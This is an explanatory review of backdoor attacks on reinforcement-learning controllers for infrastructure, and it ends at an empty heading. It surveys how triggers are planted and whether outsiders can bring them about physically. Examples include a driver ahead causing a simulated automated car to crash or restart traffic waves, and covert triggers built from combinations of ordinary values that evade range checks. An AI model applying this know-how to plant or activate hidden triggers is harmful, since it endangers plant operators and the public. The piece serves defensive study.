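# Physically realizable triggers for backdoors in learned infrastructure controllers

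## Learned controllers, backdoors and triggers

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model that turns measurements of a physical plant into control actions, such as how far to open a valve or when to change a traffic light. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in the model during training and that stays dormant until a chosen condition, the trigger, appears in the controller's measurements. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger can be a small pattern that an attacker adds to a picture. The idea is harder to apply to infrastructure because temperatures, flows and loads are physically linked, so an arbitrary combination of values may never occur in a running plant. Some of these quantities do respond to outsiders, meaning people who have no access to the control network and can influence the plant's inputs only as a customer, driver or market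 participant can. The central question about backdoors in infrastructure controllers is which triggers an outsider could bring about, and how reliably.

### The control loop

Data-centre cooling is one example of infrastructure that a learned controller can operate. Cold water runs through air-cooling units, which blow chilled air towards racks of servers, and a controller sets how hard each unit works. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned controller to operate these units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China.

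Every two to five minutes, the controller receives an observation, the set of values that reach it at one control step. Here an observation is about 80 numbers, mostly temperatures and humidities around the racks and readings from the cooling units. It also includes two kinds of value that the units don't control, the temperature of the water arriving from the chillers and the power the servers draw. The controller then outputs an action, which is a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, or 22 numbers for a room with 11 units. The room warms or cools in response, and the next observation reflects both the action and what the servers did in the meantime.

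Reinforcement learning (RL) methods adjust a model to collect as much reward as possible over time, where the reward is a score for how well the model performs its task. Zhan and colleagues calculate the reward by subtracting penalties from a constant. One penalty grows with the cube of each fan's speed, because a fan's power consumption does too, and another grows with the valve openings. The temperature penalties have the form ln(1 + e^(T − limit)), which is close to zero well below the limit and rises almost degree for degree above it. In about 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, the controller used 14–21% less cooling energy than conventional control, and the team observed no temperature violations.

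Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, write the same loop for a power grid as

s(t+1) = f( s(t), a(t), v(t) ),

where s is the state of the grid, a the control action and v the external inputs, such as demand and renewable generation. The controller chooses a. It does not choose v. In the data centre v includes the server load, which depends on the jobs that users submit, and this term is where an outsider's influence enters the loop.

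### Where learned controllers run

A few learned controllers have reached working plants. The automation company Yokogawa (2025) reported that several RL agents now directly control acid gas removal, a purification step, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reported initial reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the process's solvent) and about 5% in power. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for chilled-water valves that its developers installed in real buildings. The controller runs on a five-minute cycle and relearns every night from the building's own data.

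In other installations, the learned controller does not operate the machinery directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial buildings in which the agent only recommended setpoints, the targets that ordinary controllers then track, and handed control back when it had no safe action. (The survey does not count Google's often-cited data-centre cooling as RL because no public primary source has yet established that it is.) A planted action can do less if it has to pass through a conventional controller with its own limits than if it sets a valve directly.

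Beyond such cases, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real deployments in industry, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports that RL is at an early stage in production-scale data centres. Traffic signal control is further behind. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), many studies train and test their controllers on the same narrow range of traffic demand, so their behaviour under other demand is unknown. Those tests would also miss a trigger that lay outside that range.

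### The two conditions of a backdoor

A backdoored controller must take the planted action when the trigger is present and behave like a clean controller when it is absent. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives a recent formal definition and separates triggers that fit in a single observation from those that unfold over several steps.

The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the controller carries out the planted behaviour. Actions in a plant are usually continuous and seldom match a target exactly, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a success when every component of the action falls within a fixed margin of the target. Clean performance is how well the backdoored controller does its job when the trigger is absent, typically measured by comparing its average total reward with that of a controller with no backdoor.

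A backdoor attack should be judged on both its success rate and the controller's clean performance, meaning performance without the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues compared their method of planting backdoors with older ones in a simulated task where a small wheeled robot crosses an intersection. One older method had an attack success rate of 99.8%, but the controller's clean performance was 158.6, compared with 238.4 for an untouched controller, a loss that ordinary acceptance testing should catch. Their own method is more dangerous because it succeeded 92.3% of the time while keeping clean performance at 226.7. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated one-legged robot, which lost 2.18% of its performance without the trigger and up to 82.31% with it.

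Both measures apply only once the trigger is present. In the simulated locomotion tasks of Rathbun and colleagues, the trigger was an artificial flag appended to the observation. This was reasonable for comparing planting methods, but the flag corresponds to no physical event. Their formal definition also requires triggered states to lie outside the normal states. A trigger that an outsider brings about through demand or traffic cannot meet this requirement, because the plant must be able to reach the triggered state. Zhang and colleagues relax the requirement and use states that normally trained controllers rarely visit. But in their task of balancing a pole on a cart, they set the cart to the trigger position themselves at the start of each triggered trial. A success rate measured this way does not account for the probability of reaching that position.

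### From game screens to plants

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) describe *TrojDRL* as the first demonstration of a backdoor in deep RL. They used Atari games and a trigger of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner of the screen. Altering 0.025% of the training states was enough to make the controllers take the target action 99–100% of the time when the trigger was visible.

Kiourti and colleagues also added a third condition to the usual two: a clean controller must perform about equally well with and without the trigger. If R is the expected total reward, π the clean controller, E the normal environment and E′ the same environment with the trigger in it, then |R(π, E) − R(π, E′)| has to be small. Otherwise the patch may simply be something that confuses any controller. Their results for the game Breakout show all the conditions at once, as the average number of game states before the player loses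 a life:

| Controller | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 613 | 723 |
| Backdoored, fixed target action, planted by the trainer | 660 | 24 |
| Backdoored, fixed target action, planted through the environment | 621 | 26 |
| Backdoored, random actions | 741 | 20 |

The values in the left-hand column differ little between controllers, given standard deviations of 364 to 549. With the patch on the screen, the backdoored controllers fail about thirty times sooner than the clean one.

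A trigger is easy to place in the corner of a game screen because those pixels have no bearing on the ball or the paddle. A plant that measures flows, speeds and loads has no similarly irrelevant input. Changing one quantity tends to change others, and the controller's response changes them again. Kiourti and colleagues thought backdoors were likely in controllers with continuous outputs but did not demonstrate them. They also left open what a trigger would be in such a plant, and later researchers took up that question with simulated cars on a ring road.

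### Adversarial examples and ordinary faults

A learned controller can also fail on a strange input even if nobody has tampered with the controller. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker crafts to make an unaltered model fail. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates evasion, which targets a finished model, from poisoning, which happens during training and includes backdoors.

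Chen and colleagues attacked several grid controllers without tampering with their training. They used repeated queries to find the most harmful change to the measurements the controllers received, limited to 5% on a normalised scale. On a standard test grid with 39 nodes, the average reward of one RL controller fell from −2.91 to −15.44, with a wide spread between samples. A conventional model-based controller's reward fell from −1.41 to −2.44 under the same kind of attack. A clean learned controller may therefore already be fragile, so finding a harmful input does not show that a controller has a backdoor. Chen and colleagues had to search for a weakness that training had left by accident, and exploiting it required sensor spoofing, which changes the reported measurement without changing the physical quantity. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger beforehand and could choose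 a condition that real events can produce.

An ordinary fault is harder for control-room operators to tell apart from a backdoor. A sensor drifts, or the load moves into a range that the training data barely covered, and the controller responds badly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that operators have seen learned controllers degrade in the field as conditions change. No one chose the circumstances of such a fault, but a single bad episode looks the same whether the cause is a fault or a backdoor. The third condition of Kiourti and colleagues suggests testing whether a clean controller of the same design makes the same mistake in the same circumstances. Obtaining a clean controller is difficult, and Rathbun and colleagues point out that if the simulator itself is malicious, the owner has no clean training data to compare against.

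### Planting and triggering

A backdoor attack has two steps, often years apart, that require different access. Inserting the backdoor happens during training and requires some control over the training process. An outsourced trainer has that control, and Rathbun and colleagues showed that the developer of a simulator can have it too, without touching the rewards. Triggering the backdoor happens in operation and requires some influence over what the controller measures. Different people can carry out the two steps. A supplier's employee could insert the backdoor without ever going near the plant, and an ordinary customer who knows what condition to aim for could trigger it. The backdoor may also activate without anyone triggering it, if the plant drifts into the condition by itself.

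Who can plant a backdoor depends on how the controller is trained. Training in simulators is common because experiments on live equipment are risky. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the danger of overheating or breaching service requirements. Yokogawa built its own simulator of the gas plant, which rules out tampering by an outside developer but not by an insider. Zhan and colleagues trained on operating records, so those records need protecting. The controller in *From Data to Valves* relearns nightly, so its training remains open to tampering. NIST describes a similar hazard for detectors that watch industrial control systems for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, and false sensor signals in that data can teach a detector to overlook a real attack.

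There is less evidence on triggering. In early 2026 two papers showed backdoors working on physical robots. Rathbun and colleagues moved their intersection controller onto a wheeled robot, which accelerated and almost never turned once the trigger was in view of its depth camera. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) used printed triggers and noted that the attacker could change only some of the robot's measurements, a limit that also applies in plants.

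### Incidents and official guidance

None of the works cited here reports a backdoored controller in a working plant. The real-world evasion cases that NIST describes involve face recognition and the detection of phishing pages. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such controller exists, because an operator would have nothing to report while a backdoor was dormant and could mistake a single activation for a fault. Estimates of the risk therefore rest on experiments and on reasoning about how plants behave.

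Governments have started to advise on guarding against the planting of backdoors. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the main document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

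CISA tells owners to find out where their training data is stored, keep it under their own control and manage who can view or change it, including vendors with remote or offshore access. It lists data poisoning, deliberate or accidental, as a risk to guard against. It also recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose what AI their products contain, provide a software bill of materials (an inventory of components), and state where the models come from and who hosts them. Vendors should also warn customers if they discover that the AI may act inappropriately, and operators should be able to switch AI features off.

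These measures reduce the number of people who could plant a backdoor and help an owner trace a suspect model. They do less to prevent triggering, because an outsider can shift demand without touching the data or the supply chain. Two other recommendations from CISA are relevant to triggering: limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and keeping a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA urges particular caution where AI directly influences control, since a problem there can escalate before operators notice it.

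## What makes a trigger physically realizable

An outsider can activate a backdoor by shifting demand only if changes in demand can produce the trigger. Most experiments don't test this because the researchers write the trigger directly into the controller's observation, where they can use any value. In a running plant, the value has to come from a sensor that measures the plant's actual state.

### Four sets of observations

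Observations form four nested sets, and where a trigger falls among them determines who could activate it. The data-centre controller of Zhan and colleagues is a convenient example.

The largest set contains every observation the controller's input can hold. The model receives temperatures only as numbers, so it would accept an observation in which the air leaving a cooling unit is colder than the water that chilled it.

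Physics and the sensors allow only some of the observations that a controller can accept as input. Water can't cool air below its own temperature, so an observation in which the cooled air is colder than the water is physically impossible. Sensors also have limited ranges, so a thermometer never reports a value above its maximum, however hot the room becomes. A feasible trigger is one that both physics and the sensors allow.

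A smaller set contains only the observations that occur while the controller is acting. A state is feasible if any sequence of actions and external inputs leads to it, but the plant reaches it under control only if the controller would choose those actions. A badly overheated rack is feasible, since the rack would overheat if the fans stopped. However, the controller speeds up the fans as the temperature rises, and Zhan and colleagues saw no temperature violations. A backdoor triggered by an overheated rack might never activate, because the backdoored controller cools the room as well as a clean one until the trigger appears.

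This set has no exact boundary. Equipment failures, start-ups and periods of manual operation can put the plant in a state that the controller would have avoided, and a controller that retrains every night may avoid different states from one week to the next.

The smallest set contains the observations that a given outsider can bring about. A customer who submits computing jobs can raise the servers' power draw but has little influence on the temperature of the water arriving from the chillers, although the plant reaches many values of both. An inducible trigger is a feasible trigger that the outsider can bring about with useful probability. For this customer, a trigger based on server power may be inducible, while one based on water temperature probably is not. A tenant who rents half the servers has a larger set than one who rents a single rack.

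### Active and passive backdoors

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, make a simpler distinction between active and passive backdoors. The trigger of an active backdoor lies outside the normal state space, so the attacker has to alter the observations to activate it. One example is a vehicle's reading for vertical acceleration, which normally registers gravity and matters little for driving. A passive backdoor is triggered by an ordinary state, without any change to the observations. For instance, a robot arm might drive into a wall whenever its laser distance sensor shows the wall nearby.

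This distinction combines two questions that can have different answers: whether the trigger is a normal state, and whether someone must alter a reading to produce it. A printed patch on the floor may be unlike anything a robot's camera normally sees, but nobody has to tamper with the camera to use it. Conversely, an attacker can spoof an ordinary value. The passive category also does not distinguish states that an outsider can cause from states that occur on their own.

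Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which a small robot does a job while avoiding hazards. The robot drives to a target in Goal, moves fast inside a circle without hitting the walls in Circle, moves a box to a target in Push, and touches the right button in Button. The active trigger was an overwritten acceleration reading, and the passive trigger was the robot coming within a fixed distance of an unsafe region. A "strong" attacker, unlike a "weak" one, could replace the robot's actions during training. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot broke its safety rule after attackers had interfered with 2% of the training steps.

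| Task | Passive, strong | Passive, weak | Active, strong | Active, weak | Active, strong, no trigger | Active, weak, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 51.4 | 41.2 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Circle | 36.8 | 28.8 | 49.6 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Push | 99.4 | 83.2 | 97.8 | 48.4 | 26.8 | 24.2 |
| Button | 90.4 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 77.2 | 30.0 | 20.1 |

Ordinary states worked about as well as altered readings as triggers. Active backdoors, which used altered readings, caused more violations in Goal and Circle, while passive ones, which used ordinary states, matched or beat them in Push and Button. When only 0.5% of training steps were affected, the weak active backdoor in Goal had no visible effect (8.4% with the trigger, 9.0% without), but the weak passive one produced violations in 24.8% of trials. Part of that advantage may come from the robot's position, because a robot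 already beside a hazard needs only one wrong move to cause a violation.

The passive figures also contain something that the active ones don't. A robot can hardly enter a hazard without first coming near it, so for a passive backdoor

P(violation) ≈ P(robot comes near a hazard) × P(violation, given that it is near).

Neither factor can exceed 1, so each is at least as large as the product. The strong attacker's 99.4% in Push therefore means that the robot came near a hazard in at least 99.4% of trials. This trigger is feasible and the plant reaches it, but its natural activation rate is very high, since it appears in almost every trial without anyone causing it. Anyone who ran complete trials before accepting the controller would see the crashes. Jiang and colleagues used a narrower test of stealth for passive backdoors, comparing the robot's progress towards its goal with a standard controller's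 only while the robot was away from hazards. They tabulate no violation rate for a clean controller, so the number of crashes the backdoor added is unknown. The last two columns suggest that the backdoor did not cause all of them, since robots with an untriggered active backdoor still broke the rule in 10.6–30.0% of trials.

Safety Gym does not simulate an outsider. With a real robot, someone could leave an obstacle in its path, which would make nearness to a hazard an inducible trigger. If the hazards are fixed walls in a locked building, the trigger occurs only when the robot approaches a wall on its own.

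### Triggers that overwrite one variable

Most published triggers for controllers with numerical inputs are harder to place. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists 53 backdoor designs for 11 simulated tasks. Each trigger replaces one variable in the observation with a fixed number, often at or near an extreme, and some designs combine several such triggers. With one backdoor per controller, the attack success rate averaged 85.0%, and clean performance averaged 0.939 on a scale where 1 is the top score. The attacker can alter observations, so the success rate measures how well the controller responds to the number once it has been written in, whether or not a plant could produce it.

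The cart-and-pole task shows how far such a number can be from anything the plant can produce. In the standard version, a motor pushes with 10 newtons on about 1.1 kilograms of cart and pole, and the trial ends if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A full-force run across all 4.8 metres would bring the cart to roughly √(2 × 9.1 × 4.8) ≈ 9 metres per second, and the pole would have fallen long before then. One of the triggers sets the speed to more than ten times that. Another puts the cart at twice the 2.4-metre limit. A cart on a longer track could reach that position, but in this task the trial ends first, so the controller never acts there.

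A trigger can also be physically impossible when each of its values is possible on its own. In Acrobot, a task with a two-link pendulum, the observation gives each joint's angle as a cosine and a sine. Some triggers set the cosine to its maximum and leave the sine unchanged. The cosine reaches its maximum only when the sine is zero, so with any other sine, the observation describes no position of the pendulum.

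The most instructive entry concerns a spacecraft that has to land gently. The trigger is a "no contact" reading from the sensor on its left leg. This reading is correct for nearly the whole flight and becomes false only after the leg has touched the ground. Whether an attacker has to spoof the sensor therefore depends on the rest of the observation, which a table listing one variable and one value leaves out.

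*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused this style of trigger in a much larger study, with 47 backdoor designs modelled on those in *UNIDOOR*. It examined how backdoors are affected by plasticity interventions, which are training techniques that preserve a neural network's ability to learn. Over 14,664 runs, most of the techniques weakened backdoors to some degree, but one, sharpness-aware minimization, strengthened them. When the attacker planted the backdoor in a finished controller for a simulated robot, this technique raised the attack's average success rate from 17.8% to 32.6%.

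In their threat model, the attacker inserts the trigger into the environment, but all four of their worked examples involve making a sensor misreport. A force sensor reports no contact, inertial sensors on two walking or hopping robots report an extreme motion or tilt, and a lidar (a laser distance sensor) reports a false speed. They cite earlier research on attacking such sensors, so the scenario is not far-fetched. But it requires sensor spoofing, which a driver or an electricity customer doesn't become able to do by driving or using power.

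Despite the different notations, these triggers resemble the active ones in Safety Gym because both overwrite a reading. *UNIDOOR* defines triggered states as a subset of the state space, while Jiang and colleagues place active triggers outside it. These definitions are compatible if *UNIDOOR* uses "state space" to mean everything the input can hold and Jiang and colleagues use it to mean only the normal states. Readers can therefore infer little about realizability from a claim that a trigger lies "within the state space" unless they know which set is meant.

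### Choosing the variable by its influence

In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise picking trigger variables and values by rule of thumb. They choose the variable with the most influence on the controller's output and tune its value within its valid range. They measure influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They keep some variables of an observation, replace the others with averages, and record how the output changes over many such combinations.

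This procedure tests only the model, not the plant. The mixtures may be physically impossible, since an average humidity may not occur at the temperature it is paired with. A valid range for one variable only guarantees that the input can hold the value. A high influence score is therefore not evidence that a trigger is feasible, let alone that an outsider could induce it.

A variable could have both properties. Server power, for example, may strongly influence a cooling controller, and customers can change it. Rack temperature may be just as influential, but the controller holds it near a target, so an outsider would find it hard to move far. An attacker who wanted an inducible trigger would have to start with the variables that outsiders can move and then look for the influential ones. Li and colleagues had no reason to do this because their attacker sets the value directly.

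Their results bear indirectly on realizability. On four tasks, they scored each trigger by the harmonic mean of clean performance and success rate, which is high only when both are high. Triggers set to tuned values scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Those set to the median of the variable's observed values scored 0.70–0.89, and those set to its maximum scored only 0.41–0.69. A working backdoor evidently doesn't need extreme values, and in these tasks they lowered the score. Extreme triggers are therefore popular in the literature mostly because they are convenient, and an attacker would lose little by using less conspicuous values.

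Another comparison in *UNIDOOR* provides only weak evidence against natural-looking triggers. Li and colleagues included Ashcraft and Karra's 2021 method, whose triggers were designed to resemble natural patterns. It succeeded 95.7% of the time on the cart and pole but only 0.03% of the time on a two-legged walker and 1.3% on a running robot. The method's reward rule probably explains most of the failure on these harder tasks. When *UNIDOOR* tested the reward rules separately, using the same triggers for every method, the older method's rule had a success rate of zero on the running robot, while another method's rule reached 95.2%.

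Li and colleagues also report a noise test, which they take as a sign that attacks can survive imprecise triggers in practice. As noise increased, the score in Acrobot fell from 0.9994 to 0.8572, and stronger noise brought scores near or below 0.20 in several tasks. However, they added the noise while tuning the trigger value, not to the readings of a finished controller. The test therefore shows how much poor tuning weakens the attack. It does not measure tolerance, which is how far an observation can be from the intended trigger and still activate the backdoor. An outsider acting through a physical plant depends on tolerance because they will rarely hit a value exactly.

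### The objection from existing access

If so many triggers need spoofing, one could argue that they hardly matter. The argument has three premises:

1. A trigger that the plant cannot produce appears only if someone alters the observations.
2. Anyone who can alter the observations can already make a clean controller do harm.
3. A backdoor matters only for the harm it adds to what the attacker could do anyway.

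It follows that a backdoor whose trigger needs spoofing adds little, and that defenders should protect their sensors and worry about something else.

A trigger that relies on an extreme value the plant cannot produce needs an attacker, unless a broken sensor sticks at the end of its scale and outputs that value. The backdoor would then activate by accident, which is a safety problem but gives an attacker no control over the timing.

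The premise about added harm is sound, and it helps to write it down. Let k be the amount of spoofing an attacker can manage, counting how many sensors, by how much and for how long. Let H_clean(k) be the worst harm the attacker can do with that amount when the controller is clean, and H_back(k) the worst harm when it has a backdoor. The backdoor adds

H_back(k) − H_clean(k).

The objection holds only if this difference is small for every k, which depends on the claim that an attacker can already mislead a clean controller. For large k the claim is convincing. An attacker who can rewrite the whole observation can report a cold room while the real one overheats, and any controller that relies on those readings will respond wrongly. Chen and colleagues showed that even modest changes can mislead clean grid controllers, but they needed repeated queries to find the harmful ones. An attacker who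 can reach only one sensor, once, with no chance to experiment, is much less able to mislead a clean controller.

The reply to the objection is that a backdoor may reduce how much the attacker has to spoof. In tests by Li and colleagues, a trigger in one well-chosen variable scored slightly better than triggers spread over half or all of the variables, so access to a single sensor could be enough. *Angel or Demon* reports success rates of zero for conventionally trained controllers in two multi-agent tasks. With a backdoor planted during training, one set of controllers took the attacker's chosen action in 66.5% and 54.9% of cases. The consequences can also be severe. Repeated triggering in the spacecraft task kept the main engine firing and lowered the average score from 244 to −883, while a controller acting at random scores −175.

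These figures show that a backdoor gives the attacker precise control through a small change to the controller's input, but they don't show that a clean controller would have been safe from an equally small change. A clean controller that never takes the attacker's chosen action may still take some other harmful action when a sensor reading is false. Kiourti and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison with their game patch, which left the clean controller unharmed and badly degraded the backdoored one. But someone attacking a clean controller would not use that patch. They would look for the most harmful change of the same size. A fair experiment would give both attackers the same sensor, the same limit on the change and the same length of time, then compare the most harm each could cause.

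The backdoors in *UNIDOOR* produce one action for each triggered observation, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep spoofing observations. This is a drawback for the attacker in a cooling system or any other plant that responds slowly. A simple range check can also reject extreme trigger values before they reach the controller.

The objection therefore holds for attackers with broad access to a plant's measurements, for whom a backdoor is mostly a convenience. It doesn't hold for all attackers, because it assumes that anyone who can reach one sensor can reach the others too. A backdoor triggered by readings within the normal range of one exposed sensor could matter a good deal to someone who can reach only that sensor, though how much effort it would save them in a real infrastructure controller is still a guess.

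The objection's first premise fails for inducible triggers, because an outsider can activate the backdoor without altering any observations (k = 0). H_clean(0) must still be subtracted, though, because it is not always small. A customer who can push the server load to an extreme may strain the cooling whether or not the controller has a backdoor. The backdoor adds most when the trigger is a mild condition that a clean controller would handle easily and no operator would think to prevent.

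## Combinations of measured values as triggers

A range check rejects readings outside their normal limits, so it blocks a trigger that relies on one extreme value but not one made of several ordinary values that rarely occur together. An outsider may also need less effort to shift two or three quantities within their normal ranges than to push one to its limit. The most detailed experiment on such triggers involves cars on a ring road, where the driver ahead of an automated car influences what that car's controller measures.

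### How ordinary values form a rare combination

An automated car that follows another might measure its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. High speed is common, as is a slow car ahead, and the gap is often short in a queue. All three rarely occur together, because the automated car would normally have braked before then.

Suppose an engineer divides each of the three values into ten bands, each holding a tenth of the samples. No single band is unusual, but the bands form 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If the values varied independently, each combination would appear in about one sample in 1,000. In real traffic, neighbouring cars speed up and slow down together, so a few combinations account for most samples and many others almost never appear. A controller with about 80 inputs, like the one in the data centre, has far more combinations, and even years of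 operating records would cover only a small part of them.

Some of the missing combinations are physically impossible, like the mismatched sine and cosine in Acrobot. An outsider needs a combination that the plant can produce but rarely does, and it isn't always possible to tell from operating records whether a missing combination is impossible or just rare.

### An automated car on a ring road

In *Stop-and-Go* (2021), Wang, Sarkar and colleagues planted backdoors in the controller of a simulated car, using combinations of measured values as triggers. An earlier version of the work was published as *Watch your back* (2020). The simulation has 21 cars on a single-lane ring road 230 metres long. When people drive all the cars, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly brake, queue and speed up again. Experiments with real cars had already shown that these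 waves form without a bottleneck and that one automated car can remove them.

In the simulation, a standard model of human driving moves 20 of the cars and a learned controller drives the other. The controller observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap, then outputs an acceleration. Its reward is higher when all the cars are near the desired speed and their speeds change little between steps. Wang and colleagues switched on a clean controller after 100 seconds, once waves had formed. Within about 50 seconds, it had smoothed the traffic into a nearly steady flow, with gaps of about 5 metres and a speed of 3.8 metres per second (14 kilometres per hour).

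The trigger is a combination of the three measured values, and a driver directly ahead of the automated car can partly set it. This driver chooses their own car's speed. The gap responds with a delay because it grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the two cars' speeds. The controller sets the automated car's speed, but an attacker can predict it because the controller settles at a steady speed. A controller that smooths traffic well therefore also makes the attacker's task easier. *Watch your back* points out that an attacker could use knowledge of this steady speed when choosing a trigger.

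### How traffic physics limited the trigger

Speeds and gaps have to be consistent with how cars move. The 2020 version used fixed limits for each value. The gap, for instance, had to be less than 120 metres, the length left on a 230-metre road after subtracting 22 cars of 5 metres each (that version had one car more). Separate limits still allow combinations that drivers would almost never produce.

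The 2021 version replaced the fixed limits with ones learned from the simulated traffic. Wang and colleagues estimated the distributions of five quantities that vary between drivers, such as how fast they go, how quickly they react and how much room they leave. They kept only speeds and gaps consistent with these distributions, allowing a 5% chance that a trigger would fall outside the limits.

The purpose of each attack further narrowed the choice of trigger values. In the congestion attack, the automated car has to be moving fast enough for sudden braking to send a wave back through the traffic. In the crash attack, which the team calls an insurance attack, the automated car has to hit the car ahead within a second. In many countries, the driver behind is at fault in such a collision, so the driver ahead could claim compensation. To crash in time, the automated car must cover at least the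 gap between the cars plus the distance the car ahead travels in that second. Even an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the most the 2020 simulation allowed, adds only 1.5 metres in one second, so the automated car must already be close to the car ahead and moving faster than it.

The crash trigger has to be a state in which a careful driver would brake, and the backdoor makes the controller accelerate instead. The congestion trigger is milder because the automated car only has to brake unnecessarily.

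### What the driver ahead achieved

Wang and colleagues retrained the controller on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples, about 1% of the data. They then slowed the car ahead to produce the trigger, and repeated the manoeuvre in front of a clean controller. They also tested the crash attack on a two-lane ring with 21 cars in each lane. The table compares the controllers' responses in metres per second squared.

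| Attack | Backdoored controller | Clean controller | Result with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, one lane | Brakes at 2.1 | Accelerates at 0.18 | Stop-and-go waves return |
| Crash, one lane | Accelerates at 0.78 | Brakes at 2.98 | Collision after one second |
| Crash, two lanes | Accelerates at 0.09 | Brakes at 0.98 | Collision after one second |

In the congestion attack, the automated car braked and then sped up again about five seconds later. Traffic waves appeared about 25 seconds after the trigger, and some cars stopped completely. The clean controller kept traffic moving after the same manoeuvre. On the single-lane ring, the two cars crashed at low speed, but both then stopped and blocked the only lane. On the two-lane ring, the collision blocked one lane and caused waves in the other.

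The single-lane crash attack succeeded from all 20 random starting arrangements the team tried. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 86% at the 95% confidence level. The result is more informative than most success rates in simulated tasks because the attacker's car had to produce the trigger by driving.

The attacks also give some idea of how closely the measured values must match the trigger. *Watch your back* notes that the simulated dynamics make the intended values difficult to reach exactly. In the congestion attack of the later version, the measured values were within 10% of the centre of the trigger region. In the two-lane crash, all three values were 15–24% below the centre, and the planted response was much weaker, with an acceleration of 0.09 instead of the intended 0.69. The cars still collided because the gap between them was also shorter than intended.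 A single run can't establish how the response weakens with distance from the trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the controller was vulnerable only because it had overfitted (memorised peculiarities of its training data). They trained another version with a penalty on large network weights, a common remedy for overfitting. Without a backdoor, this version smoothed traffic as well as the original, but it still crashed when backdoored.

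Running the same manoeuvre against a clean controller meets the third condition of Kiourti and colleagues, that the trigger alone should do little harm, but it doesn't measure the most harm a driver could do to a clean controller without altering any readings. On a single-lane ring, a driver who stops will cause a jam whatever controls the car behind. The congestion backdoor therefore adds less to what an attacker can already do than comparing the two runs suggests, although it lets the attacker cause the jam without stopping, which makes the jam harder to blame on them. The crash backdoor adds more, since the clean controller braked in time.

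### How unusual the triggers were

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller performed almost as well as the clean one, with an average cumulative reward of 468.2 compared with 469.2, a difference of about 0.2%. An acceptance test based on average performance would not have caught the backdoor. These averages come from only three 400-second runs, which is too little driving to show how often ordinary traffic would activate the backdoor by accident.

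An owner with access to the training data could instead look for samples that don't belong. Wang and colleagues checked how far their triggers stood out using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a data set. Unlike ordinary distance, it takes into account how much each value usually varies and which values vary together. If x is the list of measured values, m the average of the genuine samples and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the values vary and how they are linked, the distance is

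d = √( (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) ).

An example with two speeds shows why this suits combinations. Let a and b be the speeds of two neighbouring cars, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let their correlation be 0.9. The squared distance is then

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

If both cars are one standard deviation faster than average, d² is about 1.05. If one car is faster by that amount and the other is slower by the same amount, d² is 20. A range check would accept all of these speeds because each is ordinary on its own, but the mismatch in the second case puts that pair far from normal traffic.

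Wang and colleagues report a value of 15.48 for the congestion trigger and 8.8 for the crash trigger. Both are below 26.98, the 99th percentile of the genuine data, so by this measure they are less unusual than the most unusual 1% of genuine samples. The crash trigger is closer to average traffic than the congestion trigger, even though a clean controller brakes hard in response to it.

The reported values are probably squared distances. Across a data set, d² averages the number of variables, here three. If 1% of samples had a d of at least 26.98, they alone would raise that average to at least 0.01 × 26.98² ≈ 7.3, which is impossible. Squaring doesn't change whether the trigger exceeds the threshold, but it would be wrong to describe the congestion trigger as 15 standard deviations from normal.

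The high threshold also helps the attacker. If the three values were normally distributed, the 99th percentile of d² would be about 11.3, and a detector with that threshold would flag the congestion trigger but not the crash trigger. Traffic with waves produces unusual samples more often than a normal distribution would, so a defender who wants few false alarms has to set a higher threshold, and the detector then misses the congestion trigger too.

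A low Mahalanobis distance does not guarantee that a trigger is natural, because it measures distance from the average of the genuine samples rather than from the nearest one. If the genuine samples formed a circle, the point in the middle would have a distance of zero even though no genuine sample lay near it. Similarly, a trigger can fall within the threshold even if traffic never produces that combination of values. The 2020 version avoided this problem by scaling the values to make them comparable, then choosing triggers close to individual genuine samples. Neither method gives the natural activation rate. Estimating it would require recording a long period of ordinary driving and counting how often the measured values came close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor.

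### Two detection methods that failed

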